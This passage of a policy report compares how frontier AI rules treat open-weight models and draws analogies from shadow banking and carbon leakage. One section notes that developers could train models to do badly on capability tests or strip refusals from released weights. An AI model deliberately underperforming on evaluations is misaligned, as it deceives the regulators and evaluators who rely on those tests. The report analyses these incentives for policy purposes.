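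Removing a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million, so a developer of open weights could have faced a lawsuit over a version it had never seen. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in August 2024 that developers can't predict every use of their models and that the bill would damage open-source work. In the bill's defense, only the original developer can test a model before strangers get it, and the developer chooses to make a release that nobody can undo. The bill also required only reasonable care, and its shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control.

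Much of this dispute is about what a developer can foresee. A developer can't foresee every use, but it can easily foresee that someone will remove the model's refusals, and it can test a version without them. It would have much more trouble anticipating a new ability that someone else trained into the model a year later.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for a different reason, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ threshold anyway, but dropped the developer's responsibility for other people's copies of its model.

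### The bills in Congress

Three bills would replace the voluntary American arrangements with law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and mentions no exemption for open weights, although a short comparison could easily leave one out.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. If "release" includes publishing weights, the act would affect open-weight developers more than the other bills would, because the government could refuse approval before the weights were public, when refusal would still have an effect. Independent organisations, rather than the government, would do the testing.

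The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, who released an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. The testing wouldn't depend on the release plan, so a developer couldn't avoid it by deciding later to publish the weights. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This partly revives the dispute over SB 1047, because a court would have to decide whether a fine-tuned copy is still the developer's model. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

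Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. According to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version based coverage on computing power, revenue and spending, and required large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. The July version would also have stopped states from passing some new laws, which the revision would not do.

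Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced an earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in 2025. It counts open-source release as deployment and prohibits it unless the developer is taking part in a federal evaluation programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to hand over their weights and training data on request. None of these bills has become law, and any that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

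### China's draft export controls

Export controls can restrict publication itself. China published draft controls in October 2026, and if the final rules cover model weights and count a public download as an export, a Chinese developer would need permission before publishing a controlled model, because foreigners could download it. Huxiu had warned in August that Chinese companies seeking European customers might face domestic limits on sending frontier weights abroad.

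Strict controls would fit poorly with China's approach so far. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy to expand global dependence, and says that a money-making phase has begun. Controls on only the best models would fit that account better, since China could keep those models for paying customers and let developers give away the rest.

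The US once took the opposite approach to weights. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 controlled exports of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but did not cover published weights. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

If China did restrict open releases, fewer powerful models might reach the public untested, but only as a side effect. An export official deciding whether a model is too valuable to share has no particular reason to test whether it can help someone make a weapon.

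### What each trigger invites a developer to change

A rule based on how a model is released gives the developer a reason to publish the weights, or at least to say that it plans to, and neither requires changing the model.

A compute threshold gives developers a reason to train just below it. They can also make a model more capable with the same amount of training compute by training it on a stronger model's answers (distillation), or by letting it do more computation each time someone uses it. The EU and California both count a developer's later training toward the total, so splitting training into stages doesn't keep a model below the threshold. The 2025 version of New York's rules also covered some distilled models.

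Revenue thresholds give developers a reason to put a model in a smaller company. California counts affiliates' revenue, so a developer can't avoid the $500 million threshold by moving a model to an affiliate, but an independent start-up could still stay below it. Companies that give away their main product are more likely to be under the threshold, so a revenue test can leave out some open-weight developers without mentioning open weights.

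If a rule covers models based on their measured ability, a developer can avoid the rule by removing the dangerous ability, which the public would welcome, or by training the model to do badly on the test. A secret benchmark makes the second harder. With open weights, even a genuine removal may not last, because other people can try to train the ability back in.

| Regime | What triggers coverage | Treatment of open weights | Legal force |
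|---|---|---|---|
| US framework, August 2026 | Ability and closed release | Exempt | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, basic duties | General-purpose model, usually above 10²³ operations | Relief from some paperwork if the licence is open | Binding |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Ability matching the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | No relief | Binding, with fines possible since August 2026 |
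| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Covered; publishing counts as deployment | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Covered | Binding from January 2027 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Covered, along with many modified copies | Vetoed in 2024 |
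| FRONTIER Act | Computing power, revenue and spending (July version) | No exemption reported | Bill |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | No exemption reported | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal use or release of a frontier model | No exemption reported | Discussion draft |
| China's export controls, October 2026 | Export of controlled technology | Could restrict publication, depending on the final scope | Draft |

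## What happened when bank rules left shadow banking out?

Bank regulators have worked with partial rules for much longer than AI evaluators have. Since the late 1980s, international standards have required banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Many lenders aren't banks and don't have to meet those standards, so economists have had many chances to study what happens when a rule covers only some kinds of lending. Whether publishing model weights is a comparable way to avoid testing is a separate question.

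Shadow banking is bank-like business done off banks' balance sheets or outside banks altogether, under lighter regulation. The category includes ordinary mortgage companies. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) describes shadow banking as running "in the shadow of the regulated banks".

Regulatory arbitrage is a narrower term for changing the form or place of an activity to escape a rule while the substance and risk stay much the same. A bank is practising arbitrage if it moves loans into a separate legal entity but still covers the losses on them. If the bank stops making such loans and an unrelated finance company wins the customers, that isn't arbitrage, but the rule still no longer covers the lending. Both happened in the United States between 2000 and 2015, with rather different results.

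### Conduits before 2007

A conduit was a legal entity that a bank set up to buy loans and securities. It typically bought assets that matured in three to five years and paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, a kind of IOU that usually came due within 30 days. It sold new paper to pay off the old as it came due. The buyers were mainly money market funds, which could legally buy only paper with top credit ratings. To satisfy these funds, the bank promised to cover the payments if the conduit couldn't.

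The capital a bank needed depended on the wording of that promise. Under the first Basel standard, an international agreement of 1988, a bank needed capital equal to 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. Ordinary corporate loans had a weight of 100 per cent, so a bank holding $100 million of them needed $8 million of capital. If the bank put the loans in a conduit and promised to cover any defaults (a credit guarantee), regulators treated it as still owning the loans and required the same $8 million. But if it promised, for less than a year, only to provide cash when the conduit couldn't sell new paper (a liquidity guarantee), it needed no capital.

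A liquidity guarantee covered nearly the same losses as a credit guarantee. The bank didn't have to pay once the conduit's assets were in default, but banks defined default so that investors could almost always be repaid first. The usual trigger was a downgrade below investment grade or a high rate of missed payments. Both take time, and half of the outstanding paper matured within 28 days. An investor who saw trouble coming could decline to buy new paper and collect the full amount from the bank.

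In July 2004, US regulators set the capital requirement for liquidity guarantees at a tenth of the normal level. A bank guaranteeing the same $100 million of loans then needed $0.8 million of capital ($100 million × 10% × 8%).

| How a bank held $100 million of corporate loans | Capital needed |
|---|---|
| On its own books | $8 million |
| In a conduit with a credit guarantee | $8 million |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee of under a year, before the 2004 US rule | None |
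| In a conduit with the same guarantee, under the 2004 US rule | $0.8 million |
| In a conduit with the same guarantee, under the later Basel II standard in Europe | About $1.6 million |
| In a conduit, under Spanish or Portuguese rules | $8 million |

Most conduits with liquidity guarantees also had a small credit guarantee covering 5 to 10 per cent of their assets, so Acharya and colleagues put the effective capital saving at 90 to 95 per cent. Suppose shareholders' money costs a bank 10 percentage points a year more than borrowed money. For $100 million of loans, holding $8 million of capital then costs an extra $800,000 a year, while holding $0.8 million costs an extra $80,000. The bank saves $720,000 a year, or 0.72 per cent of the loans' value, which is a lot when lenders compete over fractions of a percentage point.

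Asset-backed commercial paper grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007, when it exceeded the roughly $940 billion of US Treasury bills outstanding. Credit of nearly every kind was booming, so the timing of the growth is better evidence about capital rules than its size. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, having used similar entities to hide its debts. The body that sets US accounting standards then began a review that threatened to put conduits back on banks' balance sheets, and banks might have needed the full $8 million. The market stopped growing in late 2001 and stayed flat until late 2004, when the new capital rule had removed the threat. The rule raised the requirement from nothing to $0.8 million, a tenth of what banks had feared.

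American banks also had to pass a simpler test that compared capital with total assets, and the new accounting rules would have counted conduits in that total. A bank could avoid this by selling notes to outside investors who agreed to absorb the conduit's expected losses. The notes could be small because expected losses on highly rated assets were tiny. An industry body, the Counterparty Risk Management Policy Group, estimated their size at a tenth of one per cent of conduit assets, or $100,000 for a $100 million conduit. Citibank restructured two conduits with $93 billion of paper to keep them off its books, where less than $1 billion of conduit assets remained, but it still bore nearly all of the risk in a bad year.

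Acharya and colleagues' comparisons between kinds of firm are stronger evidence than the timing. Commercial banks, which faced the strictest capital rules, increased their liquidity-guaranteed paper from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007. Mortgage lenders and specialist finance companies also sponsored conduits but showed no similar rise. Spain and Portugal required banks to hold the same capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on their books, and their banks didn't sponsor any conduits. Two countries are a small sample, and their banks may have differed in other ways, but the lack of conduits in both is unlikely to be a coincidence.

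The study also tested whether the banks shortest of capital used conduits most, looking at 126 large American and European banks between 2000 and 2006. Because conduits inflated a bank's official capital ratio, the study used a cruder one, equity divided by total assets. When a bank's ratio was one standard deviation higher (2.6 percentage points), its conduit paper with liquidity guarantees was lower by 10.4 per cent of its equity, about 40 per cent of the average. The relationship was weak and not statistically significant with the official ratio.

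Banks short of capital might have used conduits because they had a taste for risk, rather than to save capital. To check, Acharya and colleagues repeated the analysis for conduits with credit guarantees, which carried the same risk but saved no capital, and found no significant relationship. This is weaker support than it sounds, because banks had so little of this commercial paper, 1.8 per cent of equity on average, that the estimates can't rule out an effect of the same proportional size as in the original analysis. The rarity of credit guarantees is arguably better evidence, because a bank that didn't care about capital would have had little reason to avoid them.

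On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest that conduits paid on overnight paper jumped from 0.10 to 1.50 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's main rate. Money market funds stopped renewing this paper, and by December the market for it had shrunk to $833 billion.

The funds mostly got their money back. Investors with liquidity guarantees lost nothing, and only 2.5 per cent of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008. The banks bore the losses, which Acharya and colleagues estimate at between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming the assets lost between 5 and 15 per cent of their value. The banks held very little capital to cover even the low estimate. ABN Amro, a Dutch bank, had conduits with $68.6 billion of paper at the start of 2007, more than twice its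 regulatory capital of $31.2 billion.

The stock market reacted to the same exposure. In the three days around 9 August, shares in a bank whose conduit paper equalled its equity returned about 1.1 percentage points less than shares in a bank with no conduits. Over a month, the difference was 2.3 points. The capital rules had moved assets off the banks' books but left most of the risk with them.

### Mortgages after 2008

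The shadow banks in the American mortgage market were separate companies that lent without taking deposits. Their share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, according to *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018). During those years, regulators made mortgage lending more burdensome for banks, while online lenders made applying for a loan much easier. The researchers tried to separate the effects of these two changes.

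The researchers began with four increases in the burden on banks. Capital requirements rose, and so did the threat of lawsuits over earlier mortgages. Rules became stricter on the treatment of mortgage servicing rights, which are contracts to collect borrowers' payments for a fee. The government also closed the Office of Thrift Supervision, and many of the lenders it had overseen moved to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). These changes affected some parts of the country more than others, depending on which banks operated there, so the researchers could compare how lending changed in heavily and lightly affected areas. This helps to rule out causes that affected the whole country at once, such as falling interest rates.

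Banks retreated where the constraints on them grew, and shadow banks "partially filled these gaps", as Buchak and colleagues put it. Some of the lost bank lending therefore didn't reappear elsewhere, so a rule can push activity beyond its reach and still reduce the total.

The researchers built a quantitative model of the mortgage market to estimate what caused shadow banks' growth. They attributed roughly 60 per cent of the growth to regulation and 30 per cent to technology. If, for example, shadow banks' share of the market had risen from 25 to 50 per cent, regulation would account for 15 of those 25 percentage points and technology for 7.5. The 60 per cent figure is a share of shadow banks' growth, so it doesn't mean that 60 per cent of the lending banks gave up went to shadow banks, or that most shadow bank loans existed because of regulation.

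The estimated split between regulation and technology depends on the model. A May 2017 draft attributed up to 55 per cent of the growth to regulation and another 35 per cent to technology, according to Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'*. The five-point difference between drafts is small, but it shows that the 60 per cent figure is an estimate rather than a measurement. "Regulation" here also includes lawsuits and a change of supervisor, so it can cover a bank that gives up a type of mortgage because it fears being sued, which is different from avoiding a capital rule.

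The prices online lenders charged support the idea that technology mattered in its own right. Their interest rates were 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points higher than other lenders', which adds roughly $450 in the first year of a $300,000 loan. If they had grown only because they avoided the cost of regulation, they would probably have won customers by charging less. Buchak and colleagues concluded that online lenders seemed to offer a better product.

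Online lenders relied almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages and guarantee them against default. When Fannie Mae bought a standard mortgage, it took on the default risk whether the seller was a bank or an online lender. Mostly, the business of finding borrowers, processing loans and collecting payments moved from banks to online lenders. That shift can still cause harm, because a lender without deposits can run out of cash in a crisis, but this is a different problem from a bank secretly keeping the risk on $93 billion in conduits.

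### The leveraged lending guidance of 2013

Leveraged lending means lending to companies that already have a lot of debt, often so that a private equity firm can buy them. On 21 March 2013 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending*, which told banks to adopt clear, measurable lending standards, test how their loans would perform in bad conditions, and report to management at least quarterly. The agencies also signalled concern about loans that left a company owing more than six times its yearly earnings before interest, tax and certain accounting charges.

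Congress hadn't passed a law requiring any of this, which makes the guidance the nearest banking parallel to a voluntary testing framework. Banks still had good reason to follow it, since the agencies inspected them regularly and could cause them problems in other ways. The guidance applied only to institutions the agencies supervised, so a private credit fund, which lends investors' money directly to companies, could ignore it.

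At first the banks didn't change much either. In *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018) found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after the agencies clarified it by publishing answers to frequently asked questions in November 2014, about 20 months after the guidance itself. This pattern is evidence that banks were responding to the guidance. If they had been leaving the business because of a change in the economy, there would be no obvious reason for them to wait for the clarification, or for the most closely supervised banks to react most.

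Non-bank lenders took over some of the business. Kim and colleagues didn't find that these lenders used looser standards than banks, so the guidance doesn't seem to have driven companies towards recklessly easy credit. But non-banks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to pay for the new loans. This is hard to confirm because it would require tracing a particular bank loan through a fund to a particular company.

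If that is where the money went, the banks kept some of the risk, though probably less than before. Suppose a bank decides not to lend $100 million to an indebted company, and a fund makes the loan instead. The fund uses $60 million from its investors and borrows $40 million from the same bank. If the company fails and the loan loses half its value, the fund's investors lose $50 million and the bank gets its $40 million back. The bank loses money only if the loan loses more than $60 million. If a conduit had made the loan, the bank would have taken nearly the whole loss.

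The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the guidance was legally a rule and that the agencies should have submitted it to Congress for review, which they never did. In November 2025, members of the House Financial Services Committee complained that examiners had kept enforcing it after that finding, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025). If the members were right, the guidance was quite close to a binding rule for banks.

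The OCC and FDIC withdrew from the guidance on 5 December 2025. In a joint release, they blamed it for a significant drop in banks' share of leveraged lending and for "pushing this type of lending outside of the regulatory perimeter" (OCC, 2025). Agencies have an interest in describing a rule they are scrapping as harmful, but Kim and colleagues had found the same shift seven years earlier. The agencies now expect banks to define leveraged loans themselves and to follow general principles of sound lending.

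So the growth of lenders outside the rule became an argument for dropping it for banks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also pointed to the trillion-dollar private credit market as a sign that regulators had overburdened banks, the trade publication Banking Dive reported. Martin Gruenberg, a former FDIC chair, was concerned instead that some of the big non-bank firms are heavily indebted and deeply connected to banks. His concern could equally support tighter rules for non-banks or for the banks that lend to them.

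The Federal Reserve hadn't rescinded its version of the guidance when the other two agencies withdrew, according to White & Case's *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*. Its 2013 letter was still on its website in July 2026 with no notice of withdrawal. The letter applies to bank holding companies, so a large group's national bank could be free of the guidance while its parent company wasn't. This makes it harder to test whether the guidance drove banks out of leveraged lending by seeing whether they regain their share now that two of the three agencies have withdrawn. Even if it did drive them out, they might not regain that share, since non-banks have had a decade to raise money and get to know borrowers.

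Meanwhile, banks have become more closely tied to private credit, lending more to it over the past decade, according to a Boston Fed report described in *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit* (Volkova, 2026). By October 2026 the Federal Reserve was asking Morgan Stanley, Barclays and other banks how they valued private credit loans and how much they had at stake, according to *Private-credit worries spur Fed review* (Dimauro, 2026). The review shows that supervisors are worried, but it doesn't show much more than that.

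### Growth that had other causes

Shadow banking was growing well before these rules. Acharya and colleagues cite an estimate that it grew from almost nothing in 1980 to between $15 trillion and $20 trillion by 2008. The Basel capital standard dates from 1988, so it can't have started the growth. Other rules may have helped, such as the old limits on the interest American banks could pay depositors, but so did computers, new financial products and investors looking for somewhere safe to put large sums of cash. Conduits were a fairly small part of shadow banking, with $1.3 trillion in assets.

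In a separate paper on mortgage lending, first titled *The Limits of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues found that disruptions in the market where lenders sell their loans affected lending much more than changes in capital requirements did. These disruptions included the Federal Reserve's large purchases of bonds and mortgage securities (quantitative easing). Their 60 per cent estimate concerns who made the loans, whereas this later result concerns how much was lent and to which borrowers, so the two are compatible. If a non-bank steps in when a bank pulls back, a capital rule can greatly change who lends without changing the total much.

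Arguably, some of the movement also made the system safer. Banks and conduits are vulnerable to runs because they promise people their money back soon while tying it up in long-term assets. In 2007 a conduit might own four-year loans and owe its investors everything within the month. A traditional private credit fund locks in its investors for years, so they can't all demand their money at once when borrowers get into trouble. They may still lose money, but slowly, and without forcing the fund to sell its loans in a hurry. Some newer funds are more fragile because they let investors withdraw every quarter, usually up to a limit.

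*Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit* (Volkova, 2026) reports that Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook said in October 2026 that private credit did not seem to pose additional risks to the financial system for the time being, though she wanted more information about this opaque market. Her position is reasonable, but it shows that when a rule leaves out an activity, the regulator may not know enough to tell whether that activity is dangerous.

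### When lending moved

Lending moved when complying with a rule cost much more than avoiding it. Setting up a conduit required lawyers, credit ratings and fees, but it removed at least 90 per cent of the capital charge. Spain and Portugal took away this saving, so banks there didn't set up conduits. Thinly capitalised banks, which had the most to gain, also seem to have moved the most lending, if the results on them are right.

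Firms responded to the rule they expected regulators to enforce, which wasn't always the written rule. Conduits stopped growing for three years because stricter treatment looked likely, even though the old treatment still applied. The leveraged lending guidance, by contrast, had little effect until the agencies explained it.

Customers also had to be willing to use shadow banks. Money market funds bought conduits' commercial paper because the bank's guarantee made it about as safe as lending to the bank. A home buyer could get much the same mortgage from a company that took no deposits. Where shadow banks were clearly better for the customer, as some online lenders were, business would probably have moved without the bank rules, and the rules made it move faster.

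Finally, firms exempt from bank rules still needed funding to make loans. Non-bank mortgage lenders faced lighter rules than banks in 2008 too, but Buchak and colleagues note that the largest of them left the market immediately after the crisis, and that shadow banks' share began growing again only in the following years. Much of the funding depended on banks, which guaranteed conduits and lent to private credit funds, or on the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Regulators could therefore influence lenders they didn't supervise by changing how much capital banks had to hold against those guarantees and loans.

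## How much pollution moves when climate rules cover only some emitters?

Most carbon rules apply in only some countries or states, but a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted. Climate economists have therefore spent decades estimating how much of a rule's benefit is lost because pollution rises elsewhere, and they have a standard measure for it.

Many of the rules they study are cap-and-trade systems. A government limits total emissions and issues allowances, each permitting one tonne. Factories and power stations must hand over an allowance for every tonne they emit and can trade allowances, which gives carbon a price. The EU has run the best-known system, the Emissions Trading System, since 2005.

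### The leakage rate

Carbon leakage is the rise in emissions outside a rule's reach that the rule itself causes. The leakage rate expresses this rise as a share of the cut inside:

leakage rate = rise in emissions outside the rule ÷ cut in emissions inside it

If a rule cuts emissions by 100 tonnes where it applies and raises them by 12 tonnes elsewhere, the leakage rate is 12 per cent and global emissions fall by 88 tonnes. The rate can be negative or exceed 100 per cent.

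| Cut inside the rule | Change outside | Leakage rate | Net effect on world emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes | 5 tonnes lower | −5% | 105 tonnes lower |
| 100 tonnes | None | 0% | 100 tonnes lower |
| 100 tonnes | 12 tonnes higher | 12% | 88 tonnes lower |
| 100 tonnes | 130 tonnes higher | 130% | 30 tonnes higher |

Both parts of the formula compare emissions with what they would have been without the rule. Suppose emissions in uncovered countries grow by 500 tonnes, but would have grown by 488 tonnes anyway because their economies were expanding. Only the other 12 tonnes are leakage. Researchers can't observe the 488 tonnes, so they have to estimate that figure, and much of their disagreement is about how.

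The leakage rate also excludes pollution that the rule never covered. A rule that covers a tenth of the world's emissions could have a leakage rate of zero and still leave the other nine tenths unchanged.

### How a rule raises emissions elsewhere

A steelmaker with plants in Germany and Brazil can make less steel in Germany and more in Brazil. Emissions can also shift without any company moving its production. If the German plant raises its prices to cover the cost of carbon, its customers may buy from a Brazilian rival instead.

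Investment moves more slowly than production, because a company may keep its European plant running until it wears out and then build the replacement somewhere else. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, distinguish this "investment leakage" from the decision to run existing plants less. A study that covers only the first few years of a rule could easily miss investment leakage.

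Leakage can also happen through fuel prices, even if no factory relocates or loses customers. When the covered countries burn less coal, oil and gas, world prices fall, and people elsewhere buy more.

Negative leakage is possible because companies can reuse what they learn. If a carbon price leads a firm to develop a cleaner process for its European plants, it may install the same process in its other plants, even though no rule requires it there.

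### What the models forecast

Economists usually forecast leakage with computable general equilibrium models, which simulate production, consumption and trade across the world economy. They run a model once without a carbon price and once with a carbon price in some countries, letting all other prices adjust until supply matches demand. They then calculate the leakage rate from the difference in emissions between the two runs.

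*The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford, 2012) compared results from 12 such models, according to the Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre. Each used the same base data and simulated the same policy, in which a coalition of developed countries acted alone to cut global emissions by 10 per cent. The leakage rates ranged from 5 to 19 per cent, with a mean of 12 per cent. Output from the coalition's energy-intensive industries fell by an average of 2.8 per cent.

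The data and the policy were the same, so the nearly fourfold range must come mostly from how the models were built. For example, estimated leakage will be higher in a model where buyers readily switch from domestic to foreign steel.

Earlier forecasts differed even more. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty, set binding emission limits for industrialised countries but none for countries such as China and India. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) lists forecasts of the treaty's leakage rate. Most fall between 5 and 40 per cent, but one is 130 per cent, which would have meant that the treaty increased global emissions.

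### What happened under the EU's carbon market

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues looked for leakage inside multinational companies, which should find it easiest to move production because they already have plants in several places. They used regional emissions data that companies reported in a survey by the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit organisation. The data covered 1,122 companies from 2007 to 2014, of which 261 owned plants regulated under the EU system.

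The researchers compared how Europe's share of each company's emissions changed at regulated and unregulated firms. If a company emits 50 tonnes in Europe and 50 elsewhere, then moves 5 tonnes' worth of production abroad, its European share falls from 50 to 45 per cent. If such leakage were common, the share should have fallen faster at regulated firms, but they found no significant difference. They also found none among manufacturers that the European Commission considered most at risk of leakage.

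The study also calculated how much leakage it could have missed. In the least favourable version, up to 14.4 per cent of the regulated firms' emission cuts might have been leakage. This is good evidence against very large leakage inside companies, but it doesn't show that the modellers were wrong, because the ceiling is above the 12 per cent average in the model comparison.

In another, less precise test, regulated companies' European emissions fell by about 0.5 million tonnes relative to those of other companies, while their emissions elsewhere rose by about 0.1 million tonnes. The rise was too small to distinguish from chance, but taken literally, these figures imply a leakage rate of about 21 per cent, so the 14.4 per cent ceiling depends on the method.

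Trade data could reveal a European steelmaker losing customers to a Brazilian one, which studies of what happens inside companies can't detect. In *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, Naegele and Zaklan (2019) estimated the carbon embodied in traded goods, meaning the emissions released in making them. If Europe's carbon price had driven production abroad, Europe should have begun importing more embodied carbon or exporting less. They found no evidence of such leakage in net trade or in trade between pairs of countries, using four measures of how strict the rules were.

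The evidence on investment is more mixed. Nicolas Koch, who studied German companies using confidential central bank data, told Clean Energy Wire that the EU system hadn't led the vast majority of multinationals among them to invest more outside the EU. The effect was particularly small in energy-intensive sectors, where he thought relocating would be expensive. But Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also cite research on Italian firms that found the EU system slightly increased the number of new foreign subsidiaries and had a larger effect on production in foreign subsidiaries.

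A survey of about 800 manufacturers in six EU countries found that regulated firms were more likely than others to say they would consider shrinking their European operations because of future carbon prices. These answers are weak evidence of what the firms would do, since a company hoping for gentler treatment has good reason to say it might leave.

### What happened under the Kyoto Protocol

Aichele and Felbermayr found leakage. They estimated the carbon emitted in making goods traded among 40 countries, in 12 industries, from 1995 to 2007. They then used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them, and added whether each country had a binding Kyoto target as another factor.

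Countries that accepted targets probably differed from the rest in other ways. Their voters may have cared more about the environment, for example. The researchers therefore controlled for anything that affected a country's trade with all its partners in a given year. They then tested whether a country with a target imported more carbon from partners without targets than from partners with them.

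It did, by about 8 per cent. The effect was strongest in paper and in carbon-intensive industries such as basic metals. The estimate fell to about 3 per cent when the researchers left out China and the former communist countries, and to 2 per cent when they compared changes from year to year. They preferred the 8 per cent figure because year-to-year comparisons are more sensitive to errors in measuring how strict a country's policy was.

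The 8 per cent figure is the increase in embodied carbon imported from countries without targets, whereas a leakage rate divides that increase by the cut in the importing country's own emissions. Suppose a country would have imported 50 million tonnes of embodied carbon from countries without targets, and its Kyoto target raised this by 8 per cent, or 4 million tonnes. The leakage rate would be 10 per cent if the target also cut the country's own emissions by 40 million tonnes, and 40 per cent if it cut them by only 10 million tonnes. Aichele and Felbermayr didn't estimate the domestic cut in this paper, and they warned readers not to compare their result with the models' leakage rates.

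Other work by Felbermayr points to a high rate. In a presentation, Felbermayr (2018) reported that Kyoto reduced countries' domestic emissions but did not affect their carbon footprints, which include emissions embodied in imports and exclude those in exports. At face value, this means changes in trade cancelled out the domestic savings, but failing to find an effect on footprints does not show that there was none.

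### What happened between American states

When a carbon rule covers only part of a country, there is no customs border between the covered and uncovered parts. In 2009, ten north-eastern states began the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a cap-and-trade system for power stations. Power stations in neighbouring Pennsylvania, which wasn't a member, could supply customers in the covered states over existing power lines.

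*Leakage in regional environmental policy* (Fell and Maniloff, 2018) used detailed data on electricity generation and transmission, and found that the programme reduced coal-fired generation in the member states and increased generation by efficient gas plants in the surrounding regions. Another study, co-written by Abdul Munasib, compared the member states with a weighted mix of other states that resembled them before the programme, and also found some evidence of leakage to neighbours.

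Where generation moved from coal plants inside the scheme to gas plants outside it, the leakage rate was lower for pollution than for electricity. A coal plant emits about 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and an efficient gas plant about 0.4 tonnes. If 100 megawatt-hours move from coal inside the scheme to gas outside it, emissions fall by 100 tonnes inside and rise by 40 tonnes outside. All of that generation has left the scheme, but the leakage rate for emissions (the rise outside divided by the fall inside) is 40 per cent. If an equally dirty coal plant had replaced the first, the rate would be 100 per cent.

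California began a broader system in 2013, covering power stations and industrial plants that emitted at least 25,000 tonnes a year. In *Real Effects of Climate Policy*, Bartram, Hou and Kim (2021) studied 2,806 plants owned by 511 publicly listed companies, using the emissions the plants had to report to the federal government from 2010 to 2015. They separated companies that had trouble raising money from those that didn't.

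Companies short of money cut emissions from their Californian plants by 33 per cent compared with plants elsewhere. They also increased emissions from their plants in other states by 29 per cent compared with plants owned by companies with no operations in California. Companies with easy access to money made no clear change in either place.

Bartram and colleagues argue that a company with plenty of money can run every profitable plant, so it pays for its allowances and keeps producing in California. A company that can't fund everything has to choose, and the cost of allowances made California a worse choice. These companies also tended to have spare capacity, and they mostly shifted production to plants that did similar work in other states. The allowances cost them about as much as a 9 per cent increase in their taxes.

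The constrained companies' total emissions rose by as much as 21 per cent, which would put their leakage rate well above 100 per cent. Moved production alone probably can't explain an increase that large. A company that emitted 13 tonnes in California and 87 tonnes elsewhere would save about 4 tonnes from a 33 per cent cut in California and add about 25 tonnes from a 29 per cent increase elsewhere, giving roughly the 21 per cent total. It would then be adding about six tonnes elsewhere for every tonne it cut in California. Either its other plants were far dirtier, or something besides California's rule was helping them grow. The first explanation is less likely because the researchers found that the shift came from changes in how much the plants produced rather than in their efficiency.

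### Why the estimates differ

The EU gave companies many of their allowances free if it considered their sector at risk of leakage. By the end of 2009 it was clear that 60 per cent of sectors would qualify, accounting for about 95 per cent of emissions, according to CE Delft (2013), a Dutch research consultancy. A plant with free allowances can still profit from polluting less by selling the ones it doesn't need. But it stops receiving them if it closes, which gives it a strong reason to stay. The lack of leakage may mean that free allowances prevented it, or that they were largely unnecessary. The European studies can't really settle which, because so few polluting industries went without free allowances.

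The EU carbon price was also low, falling from €24 a tonne in 2008 to €4 in 2013. Joltreau and Sommerfeld add that energy was a small share of most manufacturers' costs and that some firms could pass the cost of carbon on to their customers.

A low carbon price is especially unlikely to shift production abroad when goods are expensive to transport. Suppose that making a tonne of cement releases 0.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, that shipping it to Europe costs €20, and that European and foreign plants have equal costs except that only the European plants pay for carbon. At €4 per tonne of carbon dioxide, a European plant pays €2.80 per tonne of cement, and at €24 it pays €16.80, so it can still undercut the import at either price. At €75 it pays €52.50, which makes the import €32.50 cheaper. Leakage could therefore stay close to zero for years and then rise quickly once the carbon price passes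 a certain level.

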